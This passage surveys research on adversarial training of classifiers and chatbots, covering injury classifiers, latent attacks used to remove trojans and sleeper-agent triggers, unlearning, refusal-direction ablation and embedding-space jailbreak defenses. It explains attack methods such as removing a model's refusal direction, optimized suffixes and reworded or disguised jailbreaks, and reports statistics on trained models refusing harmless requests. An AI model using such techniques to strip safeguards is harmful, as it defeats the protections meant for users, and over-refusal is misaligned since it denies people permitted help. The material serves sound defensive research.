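| Minutes to find a failure, without tools | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Quality of filtered stories | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed, and the protection extended to attackers without the tools. The attacks that still worked against the final classifier also worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so the remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones, not ones the training had created. The successful attacks on the final classifier also seemed less serious, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. The worst sampled example from the original classifier described the loss of a hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that a character's father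 had died.

Still, a contractor with the tools could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37, which is a modest gain given that the researchers had hoped for no failures.

The training did not measurably reduce capability, but it also had no measurable benefit on ordinary stories. A violent scene may need many proposals before the classifier accepts one, and each proposal is another chance for a mistake. To account for this when estimating how often an injury would get through, Ziegler and colleagues weighted each prompt by 1/p, where p is the share of continuations that the classifier accepts. A prompt with a 5 percent acceptance rate therefore counts 20 times as much as one where every continuation is accepted. Without any filter, about 2.4 percent of continuations contained an injury. The original classifier reduced this to about 0.003 percent and the final one to 0.002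 percent, but the difference between the two classifiers is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence they rated more than about 0.2 percent likely to describe an injury, which meant rejecting a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly reduced quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. In an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler agreed that the same caution would probably reduce performance more on a task with fewer good answers, such as winning a game of Go.

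### What the researchers concluded later

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview. In September 2022, he published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which described the tone of Redwood's original announcement as too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers had used the tools to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The passage took about 40 minutes to write, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

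The classifier had not even learned its adversarial examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it judged more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted validation examples harmless, although most described injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. Contractors often reused the same tricks, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates would have stopped the old tricks from working and pushed the contractors to find others.

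He did not take the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because the classifier was small and the researchers could have made better choices. For example, the contractors had an incentive to make the score as low as possible, so they tended to write ambiguous injuries. As a result, the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. The task also differed from the malign failures that worried Christiano. The classifier could let an injury through because it misunderstood the story, whereas an AI system has to be competent to hack into a data center.

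Ziegler also regretted using the same broad definition of injury for training and testing, which put many borderline cases in the final test. He told Filan that he would now define the catastrophe narrowly and train the model to avoid a wider class of behavior around it, to leave a safety margin.

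## Attacks on hidden activations, used against trojans and unforeseen failures

In 2024, Casper and colleagues published experiments with an adversary similar to Jermyn's Surgeon. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Their method is called latent adversarial training, after "latents", another word for hidden activations. Earlier researchers had used it mainly to make image classifiers resist small pixel changes while losing less accuracy on unaltered images. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures the developer has not identified, such as trojans and new kinds of attack, rather than against people who edit activations.

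### How the training works

The method splits a network into early layers, f, which turn an input x into activations, and later layers, g, which turn those activations into an output. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, except that δ now changes the activations. Each round has four steps:

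1. The early layers process an ordinary training example.
2. Projected gradient descent searches for the change to the activations, within the budget ε, that most raises the loss.
3. The program clips the result. If an altered activation lies outside the range of values that the neurons took in the current batch of examples, it moves back to the edge of that range.
4. The developer updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change.

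A small example shows how training against attacks on hidden activations could remove a trojan. Suppose a classifier's score for the right answer is 2a − 10t, where a and t are two hidden neurons. On ordinary images a is 1 and t is 0, so the score is 2. The trigger sets t to 1, and the score drops to −8. Training on clean images cannot fix this, because t is 0 on those images and so the gradient for its weight is also 0. An adversary that can move the activations by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 can raise t to 0.49 and lower a to 0.90, which makes the score −3.1. The gradient for t's weight is now nonzero, so training shrinks the weight even though nobody has seen the trigger.

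Clipping does not prevent this, because it uses a single range for all neurons. If each neuron had its own range, the adversary could not change t, since t is zero on every clean image.

The adversary can also create activations that no input produces. For example, if two neurons compute x and 2x from the same number, no input can set them to 1 and −1, but the adversary can. Casper and colleagues attribute the method's potential to these extra activations, which may resemble those behind failures that nobody has found. They also describe attacks on activations as a relaxation of attacks on inputs, but this is strictly true only if the budget ε is large enough, because a real input attack may move the activations much further than ε.

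Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by trial. In language models, an early layer worked best (layer 3 of 24 in one and layer 4 of 32 in another). In the image classifier, they attacked the output of the last block of convolutional layers. They also tried letting the adversary make larger changes to neurons whose values normally vary more, but this made no clear difference.

To test whether the search for damaging changes was necessary, they trained control copies of each model with random changes of the same size. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a random change with a budget of 0.5 typically moves each neuron by only about 0.005, so it would hardly disturb a trojan that depends on a single neuron.

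### Tests on planted trojans and held-out attacks

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted trojans in a model and then trained it further on clean data, using random changes, attacks on the input or attacks on the activations. They varied the budget and saved the model at several points during training. They plotted clean performance against robustness and traced the frontier of saved models that no other model beat on both measures. A larger area under this curve means developers have better combinations of the two to choose from.

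The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with eight trojans. Four responded to a 64-by-64-pixel patch and four to a feature that occurs naturally in some photographs, and each trigger made the model give a particular wrong label. Every model on the frontier came from latent adversarial training. It improved the area under the curve by 68 percent more than training with pixel attacks did for both the 18 held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5 percent more for the natural-feature trojans.

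These percentages compare improvements in area, so they do not mean that accuracy rose by 68 points. Norm-ball training on pixels was also a weak baseline, since it made most saved models less robust to the held-out attacks. However, the researchers who designed those attacks had found that norm-ball training could improve robustness to them, and it did improve a few of the models that Casper and colleagues saved. The choice of layer may also have favored the latent method, since Casper and colleagues picked layers partly by their robust performance, apparently measured on the same held-out attacks.

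The gains were much smaller for text classification. Casper and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa on Redwood's injury dataset and planted eight mislabeled sentences as trojans, each repeated 250 times. One sentence, about a robot doctor healing someone, was labeled "injurious". Training against latent attacks improved the area under the curve by 1.1 percent more on human-written attacks and 1.0 percent more on trojans than training against embedding attacks. One possible reason for the small difference is that embeddings are already internal vectors, only a few layers away from the activations that the latent adversary edited.

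The text-generation model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Each of eight trojans made it produce a nonsense sentence after a keyword such as "foxtrot". The experiment used two datasets of good and bad answers, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails. Latent attacks removed the trojans better with Anthropic's data, while embedding attacks removed the same trojans better with BeaverTails. The two methods suppressed undesirable text about equally well with Anthropic's data, but latent attacks did better with BeaverTails.

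Some training runs strengthened a trojan, making the planted sentence more likely after its keyword. This happened with latent attacks, embedding attacks and random changes, at certain settings and stopping points, so the adversary cannot be the only cause. This strengthening is a serious problem for the method's main purpose, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether training weakened or strengthened the trojan. One partial remedy is to plant extra trojans with known triggers and check whether training weakens or strengthens those.

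Casper and colleagues concluded that latent adversarial training usually beat training against attacks on the input, but was less predictable and harder to configure. They found no principled way to choose how much an attack may change the activations, because the size of such a change has no obvious meaning. They also warned that resistance to latent attacks could give developers a false sense of security.

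### Targeting a known kind of failure

The adversary described so far is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the model away from the right answer in whatever direction works. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. For a harmful request with a harmful answer r and a refusal c, the adversary minimizes

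−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

where P is the probability that the model gives that answer while the adversary edits its activations. Training then minimizes the same formula with r and c swapped, plus a term that preserves the model's answers to harmless requests. The adversary edits only the activations for the prompt, usually at four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget.

To train a model against attacks on its hidden activations, the developer has to know what kind of behavior to prevent, but not what input will cause it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this method to models that might leak private information, with attacks at four depths and only 60 training steps.

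Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. They combined latent attacks with embedding attacks and compared this combination with refusal training, which uses the same pairs of answers but no adversary. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. The last six rows are attack success rates.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
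|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Start of the answer already written | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimized trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
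| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combined training reduced the success of every attack that refusal training had not already stopped, and lowered the knowledge score by 2.6 points. It required nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training. R2D2, a method that searches for text suffixes during training, required 6,558 times as many on Llama-2-7B and provided less robustness on average.

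It is harder to tell how much the latent attacks contributed, because on Llama-2-7B, training against embedding attacks alone had already cut every attack's success rate to 4.3 percent or less with the same compute. When the adversary had no target, Llama-3-8B lost less general ability than with a targeted adversary, but it was much more vulnerable to optimized suffixes and to attacks that write the start of the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand, for instance by saying they needed the history of an improvised weapon for school and then asking how people make one.

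### Trojans with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested defenses against trojans on five language models from a public competition. Each model behaved normally unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, in which case it gave harmful answers. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks, on data that did not contain the phrases. The table shows the results for four of the five models. The scores come from a model that grades how safe an answer is, and higher is better.

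| Trigger | Original, with trigger | Preference training, with trigger | Latent attacks added, with trigger | Latent attacks added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone left every trojan at least partly working, and it strengthened the fifth. Adding latent attacks greatly weakened the trojans each time, but they still had some effect, because answers scored lower with the trigger than without it, especially for the apple juice phrase. The knowledge score usually fell by less than one point compared with preference training alone. The largest drop, from 46.4 to 44.1 percent, came in a run that also trained on approximate guesses at the trigger.

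This is the best evidence that editing activations can compensate for not knowing the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that editing activations solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that an earlier study deliberately trained to misbehave on a signal and could not fix with adversarial training. Their own test was easier in one respect, because all five trojans made the model give harmful answers and the training data contained examples of such answers. A developer facing a trojan that inserts security flaws into code would first have to suspect that kind of behavior.

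An image classifier has only as many possible trojan responses as it has classes, so a developer can target each one in turn. For each class, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes the smallest change to the activations that would make the network assign clean images to that class. The sizes of these changes help identify the class that the trojan produces, and the developer then trains the network to resist the change for that class.

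### Unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also added latent attacks to unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. The adversary changes the activations to make the model recall the knowledge, and training teaches the model to suppress it despite the attack.

In one test, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, with and without latent attacks during training. Its familiarity with the books was then scored from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the score was 0.116 without latent attacks and 0.039 with them. When the questions were in Spanish, it was 0.038 without them and 0.012 with them. Training with latent attacks also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 1.7 points.

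Another test used a multiple-choice exam on potentially dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5 percent before unlearning, 37.4 percent after one standard method and 26.9 percent when that method included latent attacks. But much of the knowledge returned when Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models on just two examples of the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times. Across the biology and cybersecurity exams, retraining recovered an average of 74.7 percent of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9 percent in those trained with them. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it this way, so the protection against them was modest.

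### The effect on refusal

One attack on open-weight models removes the "refusal direction", a vector that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model. The attacker averages the activations over some harmful requests, subtracts the average over harmless ones and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector r. While the model runs, the attacker replaces each activation vector x with

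x′ = x − (r·x)r

For example, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). The model can no longer represent anything along r, and it often stops refusing.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tried this attack on three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained on embedding attacks, and one trained on untargeted latent attacks at layer 4. They used 100 pairs of requests to compute a direction from each version, then tested it on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version still refused.

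| Version attacked | Using its own direction | Using the original model's direction | Using the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained on embedding attacks | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained on latent attacks | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The direction from the latent-trained version was the most effective at removing refusal in all three versions. Yet when all three were attacked with the same direction, the latent-trained version refused most often. It did worst only when each version was attacked with its own direction, and its 3.5-point deficit against the original there could be due to chance. The version trained on embedding attacks did clearly better in that comparison, at 38.1 percent.

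Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many and so make it harder to remove. They measured this with singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best account for the differences between harmful and harmless requests. The top two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the latent-trained model, compared with 54 percent in the original model and 49 percent in the one trained against embedding attacks. They suggest that the adversary made the model explore more of its activation space and learn a cleaner representation of refusal, which an attacker can then find more easily.

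Skipping latent training does not protect a developer who releases a model's weights from the stronger direction. Anyone who downloads the original model could do the training, extract the direction and use it on the original, where it cut refusals from 20.4 to 10.8 percent. The study also covers only one model and one way of removing refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses a more direct defense, training the model to refuse while the refusal direction is randomly missing.

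### Newer models and a wider range of attacks

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), a larger comparison, found that targeted latent training still works against most jailbreaks but has greater drawbacks than the original results suggested. Chen, Wang and colleagues retrained three chatbots with targeted latent training and with their own variant, then ran seven kinds of jailbreak on each. The table's two jailbreak columns give the average harmfulness of the answers, from 0 to 100. The CodeChameleon attack disguises a request as a coding task.

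| Model | Training | Average of seven jailbreaks | CodeChameleon only | Harmless borderline requests refused | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9 |
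| Llama-3-8B | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3 |

After targeted training, Llama-3-8B refused 38.4 percent of harmless requests that sound somewhat like harmful ones, nearly four times as many as before. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their version of the same model answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests, but they used different training data, and their test requests resembled harmful ones only in style. A developer who checks only plainly harmless requests could miss most of the increase in refusals.

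Targeted training also did little against CodeChameleon. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an adversary that always pushes toward the same kind of harmful answer, usually direct compliance. Their own adversary has no target answer. It adds many different vectors to an early layer and measures how each one shifts the activations in a deeper layer, averaged over a set of harmful requests. It adjusts the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm of these shifts, which grows when the shifts are larger and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they are identical and 6 if they are at right angles. After this search, different vectors led the model to comply in different ways, such as role-playing, writing code or switching language.

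To find out what made the difference, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one targeted vector, with all 512 of their own vectors, and with the 64 that differed most from one another. The 64 vectors protected the model as well as all 512, and much better than the single one. They conclude that coverage of different behaviors matters more than the number of vectors. That is plausible, but they did not try 64 similar vectors, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

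Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also found that the loss of capability depends on the model. They compared targeted latent training with their own defense, which edits activations while the model is in use, without adversarial training. Latent training reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent training lowered a combined score for knowledge, instruction-following and fluency markedly more. Latent training had about twice as much training data.

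Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, question whether a ball around ordinary activations is the right place to search, because it may not contain the states that real attacks produce. Their adversary searches without that limit, retraining the first third of the network to find new internal representations of a malicious instruction that still lead to harmful output. The developer then retrains the middle third so that the model treats those representations like a harmless instruction, and the two steps alternate.

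To remove a trojan, Easley and Farquhar plant a toy one that causes similar behavior and run this process until other planted trojans, held out for checking, stop working. When a trojan had made a model write insecure code, the method made its code as secure as that of a model without the trojan, and the developer did not need the real trigger. As with targeted latent training, the developer has to anticipate the kind of harm. Easley and Farquhar did not compare their method with latent adversarial training, so it is unclear which adversary works better on this trojan. All of these experiments used language models with at most about 9 billion parameters, so they do not show how well either approach works on much larger ones.

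## Attacks on token embeddings, used against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B against attacks on its token embeddings alone, before adding attacks on deeper layers, and this stopped nearly every jailbreak they tried. Xhonneux and colleagues had introduced this kind of training for chatbots earlier in 2024 as a substitute for searching through text for attacks, which takes more computation.

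### Why searching through text is slow

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 possible forms, and an attacker can't move a token a tenth of the way toward another one to see whether that helps. The standard suffix search, GCG, uses gradients to choose replacements that look promising. But gradients are only reliable for small changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so GCG has to run the model on each candidate. With about 500 candidates at each of 500 steps, finding a suffix for one harmful request takes roughly 250,000 runs.

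An embedding attack needs no candidates. Projected gradient descent moves every coordinate of each token's vector by a small step α in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log P(harmful answer | x + δ))

Suppose a token's vector is (0.30, −0.20), the gradient is (2, −5) at every step and α is 0.01. Ten steps move the vector to (0.40, −0.30), which is 0.14 from the start. If the budget is 0.1, the program pulls it back to about (0.37, −0.27). The result almost never matches a token, because the vocabulary's vectors are sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions.

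Xhonneux and colleagues reported that training with embedding attacks took 299 times less computation than R2D2, a text-based method, but the saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with embedding attacks.

### The training objective

The main method is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each harmful example has a request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Each ordinary example has a request v and a helpful answer u. After the adversary finds its change δ, training minimizes

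−0.5 log P(s | x + δ) + 0.5 log P(h | x + δ) − log P(u | v)

The first term of the loss makes refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. The training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The second term can fall without limit, and models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore reduce its influence almost to nothing once the harmful answer is unlikely enough.

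Their other method, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model toward the safe answer, compared with the original model's probabilities P₀ without an attack:

G = log [P(s | x + δ) / P₀(s | x)] − log [P(h | x + δ) / P₀(h | x)]

CAPO minimizes (G − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for G is 2, so training aims to multiply the likelihood of the safe answer relative to the harmful one by about 7.4. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as undershooting it, which keeps the model close to the original.

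Xhonneux and colleagues set the budget ε for each token's vector to values between 0.05 and 0.3, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings.

### The original results

The study trained five chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 harmful requests. The attack columns give success rates in percent, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts by trial and error, and PAIR has another language model reword the request.

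| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 69.4 | 8.1 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 67.3 | 7.4 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 7.5 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 5.8 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 4.6 | 100% |
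| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4.6 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 54.3 | 6.7 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 5.8 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 7.3 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 56.7 | 5.5 | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 43.2 | 6.3 | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 95% |

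Optimized suffixes became much less effective on every model, but most requests to Mistral-7B still succeeded when reworded. The attacks used in training provided the protection, since CAPO without them lowered GCG's success on Gemma-2B by only 2.5 points. A less thorough search for attacks also worked. Training with one large step instead of ten cut GCG's success from 70 to 7.5 percent, though the model lost slightly more knowledge than with ten steps.

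Later tests were less favorable. When *MixAT* attacked the released Zephyr-7B model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5 percent of requests instead of 10 percent.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Knowledge exams can hide over-refusal because researchers usually run them without the chat template (the text that marks whose turn it is to speak). With the template, the CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and the R2D2 version refused 308, while the original model refused none.

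The R2D2 version refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The polite wording also got it to explain how to build a bomb. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where most harmful requests were phrased as commands, so the model partly learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. They wrote the 40 harmless requests in the table as commands to check for this.

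XSTest is a harder test, with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, for example by using words such as "kill". In the *MixAT* comparison, Zephyr-7B answered 98.8 percent of these requests before CAT and 50.0 percent after, although the CAT-trained model still answered 95 percent of the 40 simpler requests. For Llama-3-8B, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98.0 to 48.4 percent.

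### A theory of why embedding attacks help

It isn't obvious why training a model to resist embedding vectors that match no text should also protect it against jailbreaks written in text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a result on this question for a system much simpler than a large language model.

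In this setting, a prompt contains N solved examples and one unsolved problem. Each example is a list of numbers x and an answer y, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples, which is called in-context learning. The model is a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear functions, and it first multiplies each x by an embedding matrix W. The training adversary can shift every embedded example by up to ε. The test attacker can shift only the last M examples, by up to ρ, before the model embeds them.

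The theorem gives an upper limit on the trained model's error under this input attack:

error ≤ C₁ (1 + Mρ²/N²) (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

The σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is σ_min, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a fixed W, the limit falls as the training budget ε grows. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction with the σ's is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2. If they are 2 and 0.5, the fraction is 257 at ε = 0 and 15 at ε = 1. The limit is therefore lower when W stretches all directions about equally. Because of the fourth powers, ε has little effect until it is similar in size to σ_min.

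A lower limit does not prove that the error itself is lower, and C₂ does not shrink as ε grows. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also shows a cost. Suppose there is one input number with variance 1, W is fixed at 1 and the prompt has many examples. The right answer is wx, but the model predicts

wx / (1 + ε²)

The model predicts half the right value at ε = 1 and a tenth of it at ε = 3. A model that always predicts zero would be impossible to manipulate but useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

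The theorem shows that robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs in one simple system. Real chatbots have many nonlinear layers, and people who jailbreak them add or replace whole tokens to get harmful text, whereas the attack in the theorem aims to produce a wrong number. The proof also replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimize. Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 in their experiments on real chatbots, so they did not test the prediction that a larger ε helps.

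They did test the prediction about singular values. Their method, ER-CAT, penalizes differences among the embedding matrix's singular values. The table shows GCG's success rate over 100 harmful requests, and the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the chatbot's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
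|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT kept far more of Vicuna's usefulness than CAT did and somewhat more of Mistral's, but much less of Llama-3.1's. The comparison is also confounded, because Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. Making the penalty five times as strong had no consistent effect on the two models they checked. The figures are more informative about CAT itself, whose loss of usefulness looks much larger when a judge compares full answers than it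 does on multiple-choice exams.

### Starting from real jailbreaks

An embedding adversary searches near its training prompts, and jailbreaks often lie farther away. *MixAT* therefore uses a language model to rewrite each harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies before the adversary shifts the embeddings. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones. The table compares this method with training on either kind of attack alone, and with alternating between the two without combining them. "Any attack" is the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven kinds of prompt worked.

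| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | Conversation (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Embeddings only (CAT) | 12.5 | 55 | 67.5 | 50.0% | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewritten text only | 55 | 15 | 77.5 | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Alternating | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 47.2% | 54.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | Combined (MixAT) | 12.5 | 0 | 15 | 74.0% | 54.3 |
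| Llama-3-8B | Original | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90 | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Embeddings only (CAT) | 7.5 | 70 | 82.5 | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rewritten text only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70 | 84.4% | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Alternating | 20 | 25 | 37.5 | 32.8% | 57.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Combined (MixAT) | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 40.0% | 55.6 |

Adding embedding attacks to training on rewritten text lowered the any-attack rate on Llama-3-8B from 70 to 25 percent, but it also lowered the share of XSTest requests answered from 84.4 to 40.0 percent. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the any-attack rate fell from 100 to 7.5 percent and the share answered from 92.0 to 47.2 percent. In all three models, the embedding attacks accounted for most of both the protection and the over-refusal.

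The remaining weakness was mostly to optimized suffixes. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples lowered Llama-3-8B's any-attack rate to 15 percent, but raised the cost of training from about $8 to $64. The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating them all in advance on the original Llama-3-8B resulted in an any-attack rate of 52.5 percent instead of 25.

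### Covering more of what people write

To make the training prompts more varied, Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. They give it the opening of a harmful answer and have it write prompts that could have led to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best on the chatbot, and use those as starting points for embedding attacks. They call this distributional adversarial training, or DAT.

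They then tested on 100 other behaviors. In the table, "random variations" means trying many scrambled versions of a request, and "generated prompts" come from a diffusion model, as in training.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0% | 63.8 |
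| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4% | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6% | 61.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6% | 64.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4% | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8% | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4% | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8% | 77.8 |
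| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4% | 77.3 |

Training on the generated prompts without embedding attacks left Llama-3-8B vulnerable to random variations, so the two parts protect against different attacks. But DAT's advantage on this model depends entirely on the generated prompts, which are the kind of attack it trained on. The other attacks' success rates imply that at least one of them worked on between 13 and 17 percent of behaviors with CAT, and between 8 and 18 percent with DAT.

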